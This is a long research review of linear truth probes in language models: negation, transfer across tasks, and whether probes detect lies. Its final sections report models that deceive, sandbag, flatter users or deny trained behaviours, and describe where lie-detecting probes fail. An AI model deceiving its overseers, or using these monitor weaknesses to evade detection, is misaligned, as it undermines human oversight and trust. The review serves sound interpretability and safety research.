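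Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models represent the truth of simple statements along two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way when a statement is negated. They approximate an activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

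where μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

Four statements are enough to show what happens in training. Suppose that t_G is (2, 0), t_P is (0, 3) and μ is zero. (The numbers are invented.)

| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative statements | Score, trained on all four |
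|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 3) | 13 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−2, −3) | −13 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (2, −3) | −5 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−2, 3) | 5 | −2 |

With only the affirmative statements, the difference of means is (4, 6), which points in the direction (2, 3), or t_G + t_P. This direction classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. With all four statements, the second coordinate averages out and the direction is (1, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

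The affirmative direction's accuracy on negations depends on the lengths of t_G and t_P. If the two are at right angles, a negated true statement scores |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe therefore labels negated statements the wrong way round when t_P is longer, performs at chance when the lengths are equal, and labels them correctly when t_G is longer. Real activations vary around these points, so if t_P were slightly longer, we would expect accuracy somewhat below 50%, which is what Levinstein and Herrmann found.

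The same arithmetic suggests why adding some negations helped them so little. If a share r of the training statements is negated, and each kind is half true, difference of means gives the direction

t_G + (1 − 2r) t_P

Levinstein and Herrmann's training data for the test on scientific facts had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so r was about 3% and 93% of t_P remained. Their classifiers were neural networks, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the proportion of negations mattered more than whether the data included any.

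### How well the two-direction account fits

Bürger and colleagues used six topics from the Azaria–Mitchell and Marks–Tegmark lists, each with a negated version, and worked mainly with LLaMA3-8B. They estimated t_G and t_P on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction, t_G, was accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, was accurate on affirmative statements but had close to 0% accuracy on negated ones, as the account predicts. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

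For these tests, they subtracted each dataset's average activation, which wouldn't be possible for a single new statement. They then built a classifier that doesn't need this step and compared it with logistic regression on the same balanced data. On unseen topics, the new classifier scored 93.9% and logistic regression 94.5%. The balanced data, rather than the new classifier, therefore seems to fix the negation failure, since the older method worked about as well with the same data. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither method had seen, the new classifier scored 75% and logistic regression 70%. The new classifier also did well on lies in role-play, although detecting lies has its own problems.

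Two directions don't capture all of the difference between true and false statements. Bürger and colleagues averaged the true and the false statements separately in each dataset and found that the two main axes accounted for a little over 60% of the variation between these averages. When they removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it didn't transfer to other kinds of statement. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth. Because a probe trained on one topic can pick up these features, they used equal numbers of statements from each topic.

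The choice of axes is also partly a matter of description, because one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones would span the same plane. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes t_G as the sum of the affirmative and negated directions and t_P as their difference. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because number comparisons in their model separated only along t_G. That result may vary between models, because "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B.

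In the table above, t_P tracks whether the sentence would be true without the "not". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found this pattern in Llama-2 using the cities data. One direction separated true from false statements, another separated statements by whether they would be true without the "not", and a third separated affirmative from negated statements. This fits Marks and Tegmark's guess about "close association", since Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

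Negation was the easiest of Levinstein and Herrmann's alternatives to test, because inserting "not" changes the truth of a sentence but keeps its subject the same. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", and Bürger and colleagues drew on the same lists. The assumption that falsehood is the opposite of truth may also be too strong. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites. They were less opposed for the probe that generalised better.

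## Does the truth direction carry over to new kinds of statement and task?

A truth probe trained on one dataset often does little better than guessing on another, but a probe trained on several kinds of data usually works on all of them. Some researchers take this as evidence that models have many separate truth directions. Others take it as evidence of one shared direction that researchers can't find with a single dataset. The studies on each side also differ in what they label as true, which explains some of the conflict.

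### From misconceptions to other questions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They then tested the probes on eight other datasets: three of short factual questions, two of news summaries and three that involve recognising the right ending to a text. In every dataset, the task was to classify the answer paired with an input as right or wrong, and guessing scores 50%.

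| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0% | 63.3% |

Fine-tuning transferred almost as badly as the probes, even though it adjusts all of the model's weights and so isn't limited to a single direction. This suggests that TruthfulQA, more than the linear method, caused the poor transfer.

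The probes may also have ranked answers better than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at zero for every dataset, and the difference-of-means probe scored between 49.6% and 53.1% on all eight. A badly placed threshold could produce such results, as it did with Tsatsos's harm probes, and AUROC would show whether that happened here.

Other single datasets gave better results. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post, trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using combinations of 18 datasets, eight methods and ten layers. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. The probe that generalised best averaged 93% on this measure and was trained on encyclopedia articles paired with right and wrong topic labels.

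That measure overstates how well weak probes do on hard datasets. If the best directly trained probe, which serves as the reference, scores 62.5%, a probe that guesses at random and scores 50% counts as recovering 80% of that accuracy. A commenter raised a similar worry, and the author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible but were not in the post. On city statements joined by "and", the reference accuracy was 99.3%, so guessing would recover only about half of it.

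### Does the model know when it is wrong?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used AUROC, so a misplaced threshold can't explain their results. They had the model write its own answers to questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, and a probe predicted the mark from the activation at the end of the answer. They report mainly on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with similar results for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

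Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, was above 0.7. When Azizian and colleagues restricted each probe to a few of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the dimensions they used.

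Performance still dropped sharply when probes were trained on six of the tasks and tested on the seventh. It also dropped sharply for a more flexible classifier with 16 small networks, each of which could specialise in some of the inputs. A further test aimed to keep a probe from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method tested cut the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers.

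These results are weaker evidence against a shared truth direction than the paper's title suggests, because the labels record whether the model's own answer was correct. A model that gives a wrong answer often has no better one, so it may represent its mistake as true. To predict the label, a probe then has to detect something else, such as uncertainty, which may well look different in a long calculation than in a question about biology. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) treats the correctness of a model's own output as a separate question from the truth of a statement it reads.

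### Statements that take more steps to judge

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter fixed and made the statements harder. The easiest give one city's country, as in the Marks–Tegmark lists. The next two levels add "not" or join two such facts with "and". The hardest require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. They also built equations with one, two or three operations, whose false answers were off by at most ten.

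In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes that trained and tested on the same kind of statement reached an AUROC of nearly 1 on the single facts, negations, pairs and counting with two cities. The model can solve the two-city task by checking whether both cities are in the country. With five cities, the AUROC fell to about 0.75, and most of that drop had already occurred at three. Probes did even worse when tested on longer problems than they were trained on. A probe trained on two-city lists scored about 0.6 on five-city lists, and one trained on two-operation equations scored about 0.65 on three-operation equations.

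Even a probe trained on the five-city lists didn't separate the true ones from the false ones well, so the failure isn't only one of transfer. The model may have no linear representation of truth for such statements, or it may not compute whether they are true, in which case a probe has nothing to find. To tell these apart, we would need to compare the probe's accuracy with the model's own accuracy on the same statements, which Poulis and colleagues leave to future work.

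Their results by layer also qualify the two-direction account of negation. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, but by the middle layers it classified them well. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 9%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. The even split may therefore be a stage in the model's processing, and a researcher who probed only layer 8 or only layer 20 would reach a different conclusion about negation.

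### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of statements while trying to keep their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They tested ten models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the Azaria–Mitchell statements, TruthfulQA and two sets of exam-style questions.

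They measured how unusual each altered version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log P(token given the tokens before it) )

where N is the number of tokens. On the original Azaria–Mitchell statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. As perplexity rose, the AUROC fell, and the same pattern appeared on all four datasets. Translation was an exception in one respect, since it lowered the AUROC without raising perplexity.

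Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, so their experiments test whether true and false statements remain separable at all. A poor score can't be explained by a direction learned from the wrong data. Negation did not lower the nonlinear probe's score here, which suggests that the earlier negation failures came from the trained probes rather than from missing information in the model.

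They conclude that models' knowledge depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training text. However, when they asked the model directly whether a statement was true, its accuracy fell faster than the probes' did. A sufficiently mangled statement may no longer convey the fact, and a typo can turn one chemical symbol into another. When a probe fails on such text, it correctly reflects the model's inability to tell whether the statement is true. The translations are stronger evidence for brittleness because they remain ordinary sentences, though they depend on the quality of the machine translation.

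### Training on many datasets

Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence for a shared direction comes from training on 41 datasets, grouped into 14 kinds of task. They tested on the same eight datasets as before, none of which belonged to a training task. Average accuracy was 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for difference of means, compared with 54.4% and 50.7% after training on TruthfulQA alone. Asking the model directly gave 64.8%. Difference of means reached 73.9% on LLaMA-2-13B-chat and 77.1% on Mistral 7B.

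Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if each dataset has its own confounds, because a new dataset probably won't share them, while more examples from the same dataset probably will.

Even after the mixing, a probe might detect GPT-4's style instead of falsehood, because GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for several of the datasets. To check this, I split the eight test sets by where their wrong answers came from. Difference of means averaged 69.4% on the four sets with wrong answers from GPT-4 and 71.5% on the four whose wrong answers came with the dataset. Logistic regression averaged 70.0% and 68.5%. GPT-4's style therefore doesn't seem to explain the transfer.

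The shared direction is still incomplete. When Liu and colleagues also trained on the test dataset's own training examples, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 79.1%, and on one of the news-summary sets from 64.0% to 90.2%. That last gain is probably due partly to GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote the false summaries and journalists wrote the true ones.

Azizian and colleagues also trained on several tasks, but performance dropped sharply on a new one. They used six tasks, compared with 41 datasets in the other study, and they labelled the model's own answers instead of answers supplied by researchers. Either difference could explain the weaker transfer, and neither paper tests them separately.

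### Do more capable models have a more general direction?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that some of the failures came from weak models. They trained probes on eight Llama models, using affirmative statements about six topics, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

| Models | Topics on which probes extended to negations |
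|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and their chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Requiring an AUROC just above 0.5 is a lenient test, but for negation it does separate models whose probes tend to score true negated statements above false ones from models whose probes do the reverse. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues probed the 8B model around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity-sensitive directions equally strong. A later layer might have given a better score.

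Larger models didn't make probes more robust to reworded text. In Haller and colleagues' comparison of models, the nonlinear probe deteriorated fastest on Llama 3.1 70B and slowest on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. A more capable model may handle "not" more consistently but be no less sensitive to typos.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on all the simple statements together, both affirmative and negated. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or" for every topic, though they did worse with "or" on three topics. They also worked on TriviaQA and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, which suggests that they had learned more from the simple statements than the quirks of lists about cities and animals.

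In a practical test, the model answered each TriviaQA question 20 times, and a probe kept only the answers it classified as true. The share of correct answers rose from 55.3% to 64.1%, and the probe kept 80.3% of all answers. By our calculation from these figures, it kept about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The truth direction therefore carries over to trivia, but the probe missed most errors, perhaps because the model represents many of them as true.

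As a control, they replaced the 8B model's weights with random numbers. The probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so their ability to separate true statements from false ones depends on what the model learned in training. This doesn't show that the model learned truth in particular, because randomizing the weights also removes what it learned about which words go together.

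### Questions, instructions and context

Most of the original truth probes used bare statements, but people usually use language models in conversation. Adding even a short instruction can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" The directions from the two kinds of text had low cosine similarity, while differently worded instructions gave similar directions. Probes trained on bare statements often performed worse when the instruction was present, although their performance on the simplest statements recovered in later layers.

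The instruction also improved some kinds of transfer. Probes trained on equations did poorly on simple statements about cities when neither had an instruction, but almost perfectly when both did. Asking the model to judge correctness may lead it to represent the two kinds of truth more similarly, though Poulis and colleagues found that different pairs of tasks benefited in different model families.

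The format of examples earlier in a conversation seems to matter more than whether they are correct. Bao and colleagues put five solved questions before each MMLU question, which generally improved the probes. It made almost no difference whether all five solutions were correct or three were wrong, so the probes were responding to the final answer rather than to the truth of the text as a whole.

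Relevant background text also changes the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models write true and false responses to a claim, with and without a passage about it. They then compared the difference between true and false activations with the passage to the difference without it. These two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and much closer in direction in the middle layers, but they never pointed exactly the same way. The direction changed more when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed.

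### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and some in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five kinds of truth.

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
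| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" counts as acceptable |

The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. For each of the other four kinds, Gemini 3 Pro wrote several hundred true claims and then made them false, for about 1,200 statements in all. Each appeared as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact."

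Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Some of this may come from a shared confound. Gemini made some claims false by inserting "not" or "no", and the true originals were mostly affirmative, so negation would partly predict falsehood in all four sets. It made the others false by changing numbers or swapping names, which should have weakened this cue. A text-only baseline would show how much of the cue remained.

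Ying and colleagues then built two sets of lies. One covered sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again after a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, they labelled the reply a lie. In the matching honest case, the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model repeated it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell the two apart by detecting agreement.

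The "expectation-inverted" set consists of Azaria–Mitchell statements placed after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user then expects falsehoods, the true statements are labelled as lies.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both sets. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Flipping its predictions would raise that score to about 0.72, so this probe had learned something close to literal truth with the sign reversed.

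The 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set is more puzzling. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, because the labels are reversed, and one that perfectly tracked whether the model did as the user expected would score 1. A score near the middle fits neither description. The most likely explanation is that the instruction to act dishonestly changes how the model represents the statements, much as the instruction to judge correctness did in the experiments by Poulis and colleagues.

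The sycophancy result also depends on counting the changed answer as a lie. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a professor of physics might have been persuaded, and a good truth probe should then score the new answer as true. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it had been unsure. Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which the model was fairly confident, and then only those it had first answered correctly. The results were similar, which makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

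Ying and colleagues found better transfer in base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that chat training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods and may help explain why chat models flatter users more. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when they put a much larger penalty on the probe's weights, so it is less certain there.

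### A cosine that predicts transfer

The ordinary cosine between two probes was a poor guide to whether they transferred. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including the definitional and empirical probes that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which measures how much each activation value varies and which values vary together. The weighting matters because most of the variation in their data lay along fewer than 100 directions in an 8,192-dimensional space. Two probes can differ greatly along the other directions with little effect on their predictions.

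Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. The cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes rank most examples in a similar order because the first number accounts for most of the variance in both scores.

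Across pairs of datasets, a straight-line fit on the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulated data, the weighted cosine's R² was at least 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.01.

Because wᵀΣw is the variance of a probe's score, the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of these probes was trained on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also rank them well. This makes the near-perfect fit less surprising. The weighted cosine describes transfer accurately, but it doesn't show why two domains share a direction. We also can't use it to predict transfer to a domain without labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on that domain.

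Azizian and colleagues took low ordinary cosines between probes as evidence that truth has a separate geometry in each task. Low cosines are common even between probes that transfer well, which weakens this argument. Their failed transfer tests don't depend on the cosine, so those results still hold.

### Removing directions one at a time

To find narrower directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together and then deleted its direction from every activation. If v is the direction with its length set to 1, the new activation is

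x′ = x − (x·v)v

Once a probe has found a truth direction, removing that direction from the activations forces the next probe to find a different one, at right angles to the first. Researchers repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across all the domains.

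After deleting these, they removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these last directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they erased everything a linear classifier could use to predict one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data but now transferred to only some of the other domains, which suggests that some directions are shared by groups of domains.

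The broad directions are better established than the narrow ones. A direction that works only on fictional claims could represent fictional truth, or it could reflect a pattern in how Gemini falsifies claims about films and novels. Testing on fictional statements written by someone else would distinguish the two, but testing on the held-out examples doesn't, because Gemini wrote those as well.

### One shared direction or a sum of several?

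When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it performed about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than probes trained on each task separately. But they reached the opposite conclusion, partly because adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well as joint training. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. However, directions that agreed would have reinforced one another.

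A small example shows why both readings are possible. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and suppose two models represent two domains as follows.

| | Activation in domain A | Activation in domain B | Probe from A, scored on B | Probe from both, scored on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (t, t) | (t, −t) | 0 | t |
| Model 2 | (t, 0) | (0, t) | 0 | t |

In model 1, the first number represents truth in both domains, while the second represents truth with its sign reversed between them. In model 2, each domain has its own truth direction. In both models, a probe trained on domain A gives every statement in domain B the same score, and a probe trained on both domains is always right. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even when the domains share a truth direction, as they do in model 1.

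A joint probe's success doesn't show a shared direction either, because in model 2 the joint probe just adds the two separate directions. Rotating model 1's activations by 45 degrees gives model 2's, apart from their length and a change of sign. The two models have the same geometry described with different axes, so no linear probe could tell them apart.

With thousands of dimensions, we should expect a probe trained jointly on several domains to succeed. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the differences between the average true and average false activations in each domain. If none of these vectors is a linear combination of the others, some w satisfies w·d₁ = w·d₂ = … = 1, so true statements score higher than false ones on average in every domain. Ying and colleagues had about ten domains and 8,192 dimensions. Noise could still have made their probe inaccurate, so its high scores are informative,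 but they are weak evidence for a single concept of truth.

To do well on the expectation-inverted set, the joint probe has to score true statements low after the "dishonest person" prompt but high everywhere else. It can't do that using literal truth alone, so it must also use something that depends on the prompt, like the feature that combined "banana" with the label in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment.

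Testing a probe on a domain left out of training is more informative, because the probe can't have learned a separate direction for that domain. Liu and colleagues' 70% on new tasks is the best evidence of this kind for a shared direction, and Azizian and colleagues' drops are the best evidence against one. Together, these results suggest that many tasks share some of what separates true from false, but not enough to make a probe reliable on a new task.

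### Does the model use the general direction?

Even a direction that works on every new domain might play no part in what the model says. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction to the model's activations at layer 15. The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the correct answer became about 5% likelier relative to the wrong one with the specific directions and about 7% less likely with the general one.

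Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, as in model 2 above, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour.

The test also gave the specific directions an advantage, because many of them came from lists of simple facts and the test questions were factual too. The general direction had to cover sycophancy as well, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. The effects are also small. They were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much of a 5% change has to do with truth.

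Marks and Tegmark's interventions had much larger effects, in some cases nearly reversing the model's true-or-false answers. But they asked the model to judge whether a statement was true, whereas Ying and colleagues asked it to recall a fact. Neither experiment rules out the possibility that a model uses a truth direction to judge statements but hardly uses it to answer questions.

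## Do probes trained on simple falsehoods detect lying?

A probe trained on true and false statements can flag many lies, since liars usually say something false. It is less reliable at detecting deception that uses true statements. Researchers have also trained probes on models told to be dishonest, but these probes may respond to the instruction, or to whether the model obeys it, instead of to lying.

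### Falsehoods, lies and deception

A falsehood is an untrue statement, whatever the speaker believes. Under the most common definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement that they believe to be false. The standard philosophical definition also requires an intention to deceive, but according to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers have recently argued against this condition. Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, with or without a false statement.

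Suppose a customer asks whether a shop is open and believes whatever the answer suggests.

| What the speaker does | Falsehood | Lie | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is open, wrongly believing so | Yes | No | No |
| Says it is open, knowing it is closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says it is open, wrongly believing it is closed | No | Yes | No |
| Says "The lights are on", knowing it is closed | No | No | Yes |

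These definitions are harder to apply to language models. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) mentions a version of deception that doesn't require intentions, only behaviour that causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. Lying still requires belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

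A list of false facts provides labels for only the first column of the table, because the model just reads the sentences. A probe trained on such a list could still help detect lies, because a model that knows the facts may represent its own lies as false. But a probe that relies on this should miss the case in the last row.

Berger tested whether truth probes trained on the Azaria–Mitchell statements detect lies, using 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. In three models, the probes flagged 79% to 84% of the lies, 47% to 57% of the misleading answers and 18% to 28% of the honest ones.

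Training probes on the same statements, presented as answers in short dialogues, raised the share of misleading answers they flagged to between 64% and 82%, and lowered the share of honest answers they flagged to between 5% and 19%. That is useful for detecting deception, but a probe that measured only falsehood shouldn't flag these misleading answers at all. The probes may be responding partly to how unlikely the answers are as replies to the question.

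### Training on instructions to be dishonest

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than falsehood. They took factual statements from the Azaria–Mitchell collection and presented each one twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The label records only which instruction the model received.

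The probe's training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement because a reply cut off at "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Since both classes contain the same words, the probe can only use the instruction's effect on the activations. The wording of the statements is therefore not a confound, but the instruction still matches the label perfectly.

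Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to these activations and tested it on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). The probe transferred well from its simple training data, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999.

The reported detection rates are less reliable. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce them only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The threshold was supposed to flag 1% of ordinary replies, but the code set it using scores for individual tokens instead of average scores for whole replies. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%, but did not affect the AUROC.

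Natarajan and colleagues used the same training method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probe on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information needed to separate honest from deceptive replies.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, lists of facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the list of facts only 2.5%. All the training sets were lists of simple facts, so the 2.5% shows only that one such list is about as good as another, and other kinds of training data could matter more. Choosing the best instructions for each test dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but this required labelled examples from that dataset.

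Natarajan and colleagues interpret the importance of the instructions as evidence that the probes detect deceptive intent, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. When they told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and asked whether the company had known about software problems with the 737 MAX, the probe trained on the original instructions flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

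### Other kinds of lie

To test lies that models weren't instructed to tell, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to behave in ways that they deny when asked. One type of model assumes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the relevant belief.

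Goldowsky-Dill-style probes, one trained for each model, had a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but 0.52 on these trained ones. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was again the threshold. The probes also did badly when the models were prompted rather than trained to hide the user's gender, with an AUROC of 0.68. For this behaviour, the type of lie seems to matter at least as much as whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it.

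In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found a similar drop with small neural networks instead of linear probes. They trained the networks on replies in which four models had followed instructions to tell the truth or deceive about Azaria–Mitchell statements. The average AUROC was 0.99 on unseen statements, but 0.67 on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of something dangerous. Beyond about 560 training replies, more data improved the score on the original kind of lie but slightly worsened it on new ones.

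The lowest scores came from multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, where a model counts as lying if it gives a different answer from its usual one. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.49. These labels are doubtful, because an automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Even if every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would score about 0.77, so mislabelling can't fully explain the low scores.

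### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, from September 2026, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who believe false things. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. Three models each answered 1,486 questions, once as the default assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 replies.

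The study counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant. But Cooney and colleagues note that a model may sincerely adopt a false belief during role-play, in which case it isn't lying. On that view, a probe that follows the character's beliefs could be working correctly.

Each reply first appeared after the prompt that produced it. Every false reply then followed a character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the prompt. In a second condition, both the true and the false reply followed the character prompt. Three further tests reversed the usual relationship between truth and a possible confound:

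- **Likelihood:** earlier turns in the conversation reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely.
- **Character's belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong one is "[11]", which follows it.

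The table gives the AUROC for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The first two rows are versions of the same probe.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
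| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Similar data, using the main axis of difference | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
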